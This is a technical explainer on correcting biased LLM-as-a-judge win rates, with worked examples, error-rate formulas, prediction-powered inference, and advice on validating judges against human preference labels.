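Count a comparison as a true win if people prefer the new model's response, and leave out ties. Let $\theta$ be the true win rate, $q_1$ the share of true wins that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of true losses that it recognises. The reported win rate $w$ combines correctly recognised wins with losses that the judge mistakes for wins:

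$$w=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true win rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{w+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of the new model's true wins but only 65% of its true losses, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers. The other 35% of losses are counted as wins. If the reported win rate is 56%, the true rate is (0.56 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35), or about 38%. In 1,000 comparisons, the new model would truly win about 382 and lose 618. The judge would count 344 of those wins and 216 of those losses as wins, for a total of 560.

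With this judge, two equally good models would produce a reported win rate of 62.5%, so 56% is a poor result. The errors reverse the conclusion because the judge recognises wins more reliably than losses. If it recognised both equally reliably, its errors would only pull the reported rate towards 50%, and the better model would still come out ahead.

### The cost of the correction

Developers must estimate the two error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge has compared 805 pairs and people have labelled a separate random sample of 200. The table compares several estimates, using the true rates from the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative called prediction-powered inference. This method takes the judge's win rate minus the human win rate on the labelled pairs, and subtracts that difference from the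 judge's win rate on the other pairs.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 56% | 3.4 points |
| Correction with two error rates | 38% | 12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 38% | 7.4 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 38% | 6.7 points |

The uncorrected figure is the most precise, but it is the only one that is wrong. The human labels alone give a slightly better estimate than either correction, so this judge adds nothing once people have labelled 200 pairs.

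Lee and colleagues calculate that their correction beats using the human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, assuming that it recognises wins and losses equally well, that it can compare an unlimited number of pairs, and that the true win rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval data. A judge that saves a developer human effort on one set of prompts could therefore waste it on another.

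### Error rates from another model's responses

Reusing a judge's error rates for a new model would save money, but the rates depend on which model wrote the responses. Suppose the judge in the example had correctly labelled 90% of wins and 90% of losses for an older model's responses. Using those rates to correct the new model's judged win rate of 56% gives 57.5%, although the true rate is 38%.

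Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the labelled sample and the test set contain different proportions of true wins, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Preference training can easily break this condition, because it changes the length, tone and format of responses, which influence the judge.

Fiedler (2026) tested the effect of breaking it in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The experiment measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead of win rates, so the correct result was known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's:

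| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same judge error rates across models more than doubled the distance between the estimate and the true lead, and the interval still excluded the true lead. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference gave the right winner but overestimated its lead. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each model and to weaken their claims when those rates are poor or differ greatly between models.

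The labelled sample for a win rate should therefore pair the new model's own responses with the baseline's, on the same kinds of prompts as the test. Developers may need to collect new labels after further training. The correction also treats the human verdict as correct, so it preserves any mistake the annotators share.

### Validating a judge with preference pairs

Held-out preference data can also be used to test the judge, because every pair includes a human choice. A developer shows the judge both responses without the label and counts how often it picks the one the human chose, as when measuring reward-model accuracy.

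An old public dataset is a weak test of a judge. The responses in HH-RLHF came from 2022 models, and a judge can easily separate two clumsy responses from that time and still fail on two polished ones. The original AlpacaEval had the same problem, since its designers validated the judge before developers began producing responses that exploited the judge's preference for length. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, and showing the judge every pair in both orders. Neither benchmark can replace testing on pairs that contain the new policy's responses.

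In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9% of the human preferences, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51. The correction alone can't explain the gap, because if the two verdicts were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. The judge's handling of ties therefore probably explains much of the difference. A developer whose win rate counts ties should include them when validating the judge.

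Developers should also calculate the judge's agreement with people separately for pairs that the new model won and pairs that it lost. The judge in the 38% example agrees with people on about 75% of pairs. Another judge with the same overall agreement, but equally accurate on wins and losses, would report a win rate of 44%. The new model would therefore win under the first judge and lose under the second, although both judges have the same accuracy on the same held-out pairs.
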